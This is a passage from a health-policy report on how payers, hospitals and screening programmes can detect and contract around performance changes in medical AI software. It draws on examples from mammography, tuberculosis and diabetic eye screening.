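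The response should match the strength of the evidence. Ntais and Talias would stop a product immediately after a credible safety signal. When the evidence is less certain, they suggest options such as halting new starts, limiting use to certain centres or patients, and renegotiating the price. The service would then need to tell patients where relevant, retrain staff, keep the old data and have another way of doing the work ready. For the nodule software, that could mean having enough radiologist time to manage without it.

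With software, the service can also return to an earlier release, but it would have to restore the old threshold along with the old model. It should also review the patients whose scans the withdrawn release read, which would be about 23,000 scans if it ran for six weeks. The service could run 4.2 on all those scans and have radiologists check only the ones that 4.2 flags and the withdrawn release did not. If that were 1% of the scans, they would check about 230.

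Haon and colleagues recommend that AI products in early-access schemes have staged releases and stopping or rollback rules set in advance. The nodule vendor could start with one scanner in ten, so that the new release would read about 770 scans in two weeks instead of 7,700. If the threshold no longer suited the software, this would probably show in the flag rate during those two weeks. A rare error might not show until later, so the service would still need to be able to return to the previous version after the full release.

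### Contract terms and vendors' objections

A contract can make these rules binding. Ntais and Talias list terms that would help, including data sharing, openness about upgrades, performance indicators and payments that depend on outcomes. The table gives draft terms for the nodule software and objections a vendor might raise. The numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Draft term | Likely objection | Possible compromise |
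|---|---|---|---|
| Version log | The vendor dates and records every change to the model, threshold, data sources and safety controls, and stores the release number with each result | The log could reveal trade secrets | Record which part changed and how it tested, not how it works |
| Notice | The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change on the trigger list | Notice delays improvements and urgent fixes | Allow security fixes at once, with notice within 24 hours |
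| Data access | The vendor supplies scores and flags every month, by release, hospital and scanner | Reporting costs money and raises privacy concerns | Share counts and let hospitals keep patients' records |
| Parallel running | Both releases read the same scans for two weeks, but clinicians see only the old results | Running two versions doubles the computing cost | Limit this to changes on the trigger list, and split the cost |
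| Price | The payer withholds 20% of the fee during a review and releases it if the new version is no worse than 4.2 | Results depend on how hospitals use the product | Judge the release on stored scans, not on each hospital's outcomes |
| Return | The vendor keeps 4.2 available for 12 months after replacing it | Old software may have security flaws | Shorten the period, and let the payer leave without a penalty |

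The price term needs an exact definition of "no worse". The contract should state the non-inferiority margin, the test set and who runs the test. It should keep version 4.2 as the reference even after several updates, so that small losses don't add up. The payer could also agree to a higher fee if a release is clearly better and the gain has value at the payer's threshold. That would make the vendor more willing to accept a reduction when a release is worse.

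Under any contract, few patients will have a confirmed diagnosis after two weeks of parallel running, so radiologists would have to judge the disputed scans, ideally without knowing which release had flagged them.

Trade associations make broader objections. AdvaMed, which represents US device makers, wants the FDA to remain the sole regulator of the safety and effectiveness of AI devices. Its *AI Policy Roadmap* also warns that too much regulation or inconsistent oversight slows innovation, and praises change control plans because they let companies release improvements faster. A payer's notice period would offset some of that gain. If every insurer wrote its own tests and notice rules, a small company could spend more on compliance than on the update.

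That is a good reason for payers to share one set of terms, but a weaker reason to have none. A payer that withholds part of a fee isn't deciding whether a company may sell its product. The terms could also copy the company's change plan, where one exists. The company would then run one set of tests for both the plan and the payer, adding only a comparison with the assessed release.

BVMed's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf zur Zweiten Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung*, a response from German device makers to the draft rules on measuring results, warns that companies would have to redesign existing apps to collect the data. The redesign might be extensive enough to count as a significant change under EU device law, so a duty to monitor a product could force a new regulatory review. Buyers can reduce this risk by asking for the version log and data exports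 before they sign, ideally while the vendor is still building the product. For products already in use, they could start with the data the software already records.

Some makers support measurement. SVDGV (2025) favored measuring the results of apps in use and thought this could help lead to value-based payment, provided the method was scientifically sound and placed little burden on patients. A vendor with a good product can benefit from terms that reveal when a weaker competitor's product declines.

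The terms a payer can get depend on its bargaining power. A single hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, while a national buyer can refuse it. A vendor that rents its model from a large AI developer may be unable to promise 60 days' notice or a year's access to the old version unless the developer has promised the same. The buyer should ask to see the developer's promises before relying on the vendor's.

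An insurer that pays hospitals rather than vendors has no software contract in which to put these terms, but it can make them conditions of paying the hospital. Medicare's heart valve policy similarly places duties on the hospitals that do the procedure. The hospital would have to record the software release and threshold with each result, report changes, and buy only from vendors that accept the terms. If the insurer pays a fixed sum per admission that already includes the software, it has no separate payment to withhold and would have to attach the conditions to the hospital's whole contract.

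## Whether purchasers catch what regulators miss

The contract terms above depend on someone on the buying side noticing when a product changes. Hospitals and screening programmes run the software, while insurers and HTA bodies usually have little direct contact with it. Any of them might notice a failure before a regulator does, depending on what went wrong and who holds the data that would show it.

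| Failure | Who holds the data that would show it | How soon it could show | What the regulator is likely to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shift after an update | The hospital or screening programme, in its log of scores and flags; the vendor, if it hosts the software | Before release, on stored cases; within days in use | Nothing, since each result looks normal |
| Change in surrounding equipment | The hospital, in the same log and in image files that name the machine and its software | Days | Nothing, since the AI has not changed |
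| Slow loss of sensitivity | Whoever links the results to later diagnoses, usually a screening programme | One to several years | At most, scattered reports of missed cases |
| Harm to a subgroup | The same, if it also records age, ethnicity or medical history | At once on a large stored set; years in use | At most, scattered reports of missed cases |
| Changed underlying model | The model's developer; a vendor or hospital that reruns fixed test cases | Days, if the change is large | An application, if the vendor knows and thinks the change significant |
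| Use beyond the assessed purpose | The hospital, in usage logs; an insurer, if the tool has its own billing code | Whenever someone looks | Nothing, unless someone reports harm |

Hospitals and screening programmes hold most of these data or can produce them. Insurers hold a little, and HTA bodies hold almost none. A payer can therefore catch what a regulator misses only if those sites share their logs or the payer also runs the clinics.

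Purchasers have the clearest advantage in the first two rows, because these failures appear only in flag counts, which the site has and the regulator doesn't.

Nobody detects a slow loss of sensitivity quickly. A screening programme could need two years of diagnoses to notice it, but would probably know before the regulator, because the manufacturer may never learn which patients later fell ill.

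Some subgroup failures are present from the start. In a South African comparison that Chen and colleagues cite, the tuberculosis software qXR had a specificity of 87.3% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 37.3% in people who had. In a Zambian study of tuberculosis software, sensitivity was 90% in people without HIV and 82% in people with it. Monitoring only for change would miss both gaps, so programmes also have to compare groups at the outset. Those that already record HIV status and earlier tuberculosis are well placed to do so.

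Purchasers have less of an advantage in the last two rows. A model's developer knows about a new release before anyone else, and a hospital's nightly test cases would detect only a large effect. When staff use a tool for something nobody assessed, the hospital has the evidence but may not see a problem, since its own staff chose to use the tool that way.

Regulators are better than purchasers at catching faults that are rare and serious. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 100,000. A hospital that uses the product on 5,000 patients a year would see such a case about once in 20 years and would probably put it down to bad luck. If 400 hospitals of that size use the product, the fault harms about 20 patients a year. A regulator that heard about only one in ten of these cases would still receive two similar reports a year.

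### What purchasers have found so far

The best-documented case is in Aberdeen, where new software on the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women that the AI system Mia would have recalled. According to the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?*, the team included people from the NHS, universities and industry, and its findings made possible a later study in live screening, called GEMINI. In that study, AI helped detect 11 additional cancers (an increase of 10.4%), and the main way of using it would cut workload by up to 31%. The purchaser's check therefore helped bring the product into use.

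The Aberdeen study ran Mia on stored mammograms, so the extra recalls never happened and no regulator missed anything. The studies of software versions in Viet Nam, South Africa and Norway also used stored images. Together, these studies show that updates and equipment can change results a great deal and that a programme's own records are enough to reveal the change, but they can't show that a programme would have noticed it at the time.

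Detecting problems while a system is running is rarer. A London team ran Google's mammography software without using its results in patients' care and saw within about two weeks that it was recalling too many women, but several members of the team worked for Google. The closest example of a payer monitoring live is Clalit, an Israeli health fund that noticed a shift in a blood test. Clalit also provides care, so it has records that most insurers lack.

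Outside checks have also found products that did not perform as their makers reported. Coleman and Pencina cite a 2021 study of hospital patients in which the performance of a sepsis model from the records company Epic was "substantially worse than the performance reported by its developer." This was a failure of the first assessment rather than drift, but a hospital would find either problem the same way.

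These published cases may not be typical. A team that checks an update and finds no difference has less reason to publish, and manufacturers may have corrected faults that nobody outside the company heard about. A fair test, which none of these studies ran, would follow the same products over the same period and compare the first alarm in hospitals' logs with the first report to the regulator.

### How many hospitals check

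US surveys show how many hospitals say they test AI locally. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a government-funded survey that the American Hospital Association ran in 2024. About half of the hospitals responded, and the figures are weighted to represent the rest. An estimated 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, such as models that estimate the risk of sepsis or readmission, inside their electronic records. The table covers the hospitals that did.

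| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they did no checks. The "don't know" answers are more worrying, because the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's IT. If that person can't say whether anyone monitors the models, a payer is unlikely to get monitoring results.

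McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 61% of the hospitals using these tools in 2023 had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals that built their own models and had more money were more likely to test. Paige Nong, who led the study, told McDill that poorer and rural hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may suit a different population from their own.

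*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covers a wider group of hospitals from the 2024 survey, including those whose models sat outside the electronic record. Of these, 46.7% tested most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch, while 32.6% did none of the three consistently. Of that last group, 28.2% were already using generative AI, which is harder to check.

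These surveys probably overstate how well hospitals could detect drift. One person answers for the whole hospital, and "monitoring" could mean a daily chart or a yearly meeting. The published results don't show whether hospitals retest after an update, or whether any test has found a fault. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), in a *Circulation* science advisory on heart and stroke care, also say that local validation and monitoring vary considerably.

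Meanwhile, hospitals have more to check. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals that used any AI had adopted it for an average of nine of the 16 uses listed. Among those using generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from outside developers other than their records supplier, so a typical hospital now has several vendors whose updates it would need to follow.

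### The test for diabetic eye screening

A large test run on purchasers' behalf can spare each of them much of this work. The NHS regularly photographs the eyes of people with diabetes, because the disease can damage the retina and cause blindness. Up to three trained graders examine the images. Software could do the first reading, so that people would examine only the images it flags.

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared products from eight of the 25 vendors invited, using 1.2 million images from north-east London. Vendors had 15 months to supply software that would run offline on the researchers' secure server, and none saw the graders' answers. The NHS and two charities, the Health Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, paid for the study.

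The images came from 201,438 screening visits in 2021 and 2022, and graders had found disease that needed referral in 24,479 of them.

| Product | Referable disease flagged | Flagged without referable disease | Visits still needing a human grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
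| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

All the products had, or were seeking, the same class of European certification, so a buyer could not tell from the certification that one would leave graders with about three times as much work as another. The product that was cheapest to run also missed more disease. Most of the disease the products missed was mild, and all eight flagged at least 95.8% of cases in the most advanced stage.

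The test was large enough to compare groups of patients. EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients without referable disease and 35.8% of White patients without it, so it would save graders less time in districts with more Black patients. MONA found 90.2% of referable disease in people under 30 but 76.2% in those aged 75 and over. For advanced disease, differences between groups were mostly under two percentage points.

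The study needed about 200,000 visits to compare the three main ethnic groups precisely, and the local programme took two years to reach that number. The national programme, which had 2.2 million appointments in 2017–18, would reach it in about five weeks, but would need longer for groups that are less common nationally than in north-east London.

Rudnicka and colleagues tested each product once, on stored images, so the results apply to the versions supplied. Their list of participants gives a version number for only three of the eight. Their estimate that such software could save the NHS £8 million to £10 million a year comes from earlier work on older versions, and they call for a new analysis. Some of the 17 vendors who did not take part may have expected poor results.

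The test has not yet led to routine use. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms that the committee did not recommend automated grading as of May 2026. The committee's new evidence review concluded that some products match the first human grader and could be tried in working NHS services, but it found no new UK study of value for money. The consultation closed in August.

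The programme already has a second grader check 10% of the images that the first grader calls normal. If the NHS adopts such software, keeping that rule would supply the sample of unflagged cases that monitoring needs.

### What an insurer can see in its claims

An insurer's claims data list who had which procedure, when, where, for what diagnosis and at what price. They don't include the software's score or the image, and they usually don't include the product's name. An insurer can therefore see the effects of an update only after patients have had further care and the hospital has billed for it.

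If an update raises a breast screening programme's recall rate from 10% to 13%, counting recalls over about 670 examinations gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year does that many examinations in under two weeks. An insurer that covers a fifth of those women needs two months of claims, plus the time the hospital takes to bill.

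Missed cancers are much harder to detect in claims. In the Norwegian study of Transpara, about 1.7 women in every 1,000 had a cancer that appeared between screening rounds. The insurer's 4,000 women would have about seven such cancers a year, so two or three more would be hard to distinguish from chance. If 15% of members changed insurer each year, the insurer would also stop receiving claims for more than a quarter of the women within two years. A national health service has less of this problem because people rarely leave it.

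Claims have the advantage of breadth. An insurer with members at 200 hospitals could compare follow-up tests before and after a known release date at all of them, which no single hospital can do. It could also notice when a tool assessed only for adults is billed for children. Both checks work only if the bill identifies the software.

### Objections to checks by purchasers

Coleman and Pencina want to avoid duplicating the FDA's review, which they say would require a massive investment in new test regimes. Their objection is reasonable for paired tests, because if 50 insurers each ran the same new release on their own stored scans, 49 of the tests would add little. It is weaker for local checks, because the FDA does not test whether a threshold suits a particular hospital's scanners.

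In the 2024 survey, Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models locally. These are often the hospitals whose patients differ most from those in the developer's data. A rule that every buyer must test would either be ignored or keep useful tools out of poorer places, so these hospitals need someone else to do the testing.

A payer saves money when it finds grounds to refuse or reduce payment, so vendors have reason to distrust a test that the payer designs and runs alone. This incentive also affects which failures a payer will look for. In tuberculosis screening, if the threshold had stayed the same, Lunit's update would have raised the payer's laboratory bill, while CAD4TB's would have saved it money by missing cases. A payer will probably notice rising costs sooner than missed disease. To counter this, the payer and the vendor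 can agree in advance on triggers for both kinds of error and let a third party run the test.

Vendors' trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to testing than they seem. The north-east London team needed only software that would run on its server, and did not have to know how it worked. Coleman and Pencina's proposed retests would not give hospitals the code or manufacturers the patients' data. Vendors may be more worried about a poor result. Researchers can't make them take part, but purchasers can make testing a condition of sale.

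### Sharing the work

| Remedy | What it would find best | What it would miss | Related arrangements that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared national test set | Effects of an update, including on subgroups | Local scanners and settings | PERFORMS for mammograms, built for human readers |
| Registry | Rare faults and slow losses, by pooling hospitals | Versions and results that sites don't record | Registries for hip implants and heart valves |
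| Independent assurance laboratory | Weak products, before small buyers commit to them | Changes after the test | Independent assessment of tuberculosis software for the World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Data-sharing between regulator and HTA body | Incidents and changes that the company has reported | Whatever the company doesn't know | Joint work by the MHRA and NICE on access to new products |

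A shared test set is the most practical place to start, because national programmes already have the images and diagnoses. Whoever holds the north-east London images could run each new release on them.

An assurance laboratory would test products for many buyers and publish the results. The WHO's tuberculosis work comes close to this. Chen and colleagues report that six independently assessed products had met the WHO's standards by 2025, and that the WHO stressed the need to evaluate each product as versions change. A laboratory that vendors choose and pay would have a reason to be lenient, so buyers should fund the laboratory or at least choose it. A certificate should also name the version tested and lapse when the vendor replaces that version.

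Registries would be slower, and for AI they remain a proposal. The next steps Coleman and Pencina list still include finding willing hospitals and manufacturers, setting data standards and running pilots. They suggest that an electronic records supplier could run the registry. But Richwine and colleagues report that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2025 got at least some of it from their records supplier, so such a supplier would often be judging its own products.

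Regulators and HTA bodies could share data at little cost, starting with documents that already exist, such as the periodic safety reports manufacturers write in Europe and the test results behind each planned change. In Britain, the MHRA could pass such reports to NICE with commercial details removed. NICE would then learn of a change when the regulator did, but neither would know that a hospital had installed a new scanner or raised a threshold until the hospital told them.

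A proposal for English eye screening would close part of that gap. Ophthalmology Breaking News' *First-of-Its-Kind Platform Evaluates AI Fairness and Accuracy in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* describes researchers' plan for a central service that would host NHS-approved software, receive images from every screening centre and return the results to patients' records. One log would show the flag rate for each centre and version, and small centres would not need their own analysts. But a bad update would also reach every centre at once, so the service would have to release new versions to a few centres first.
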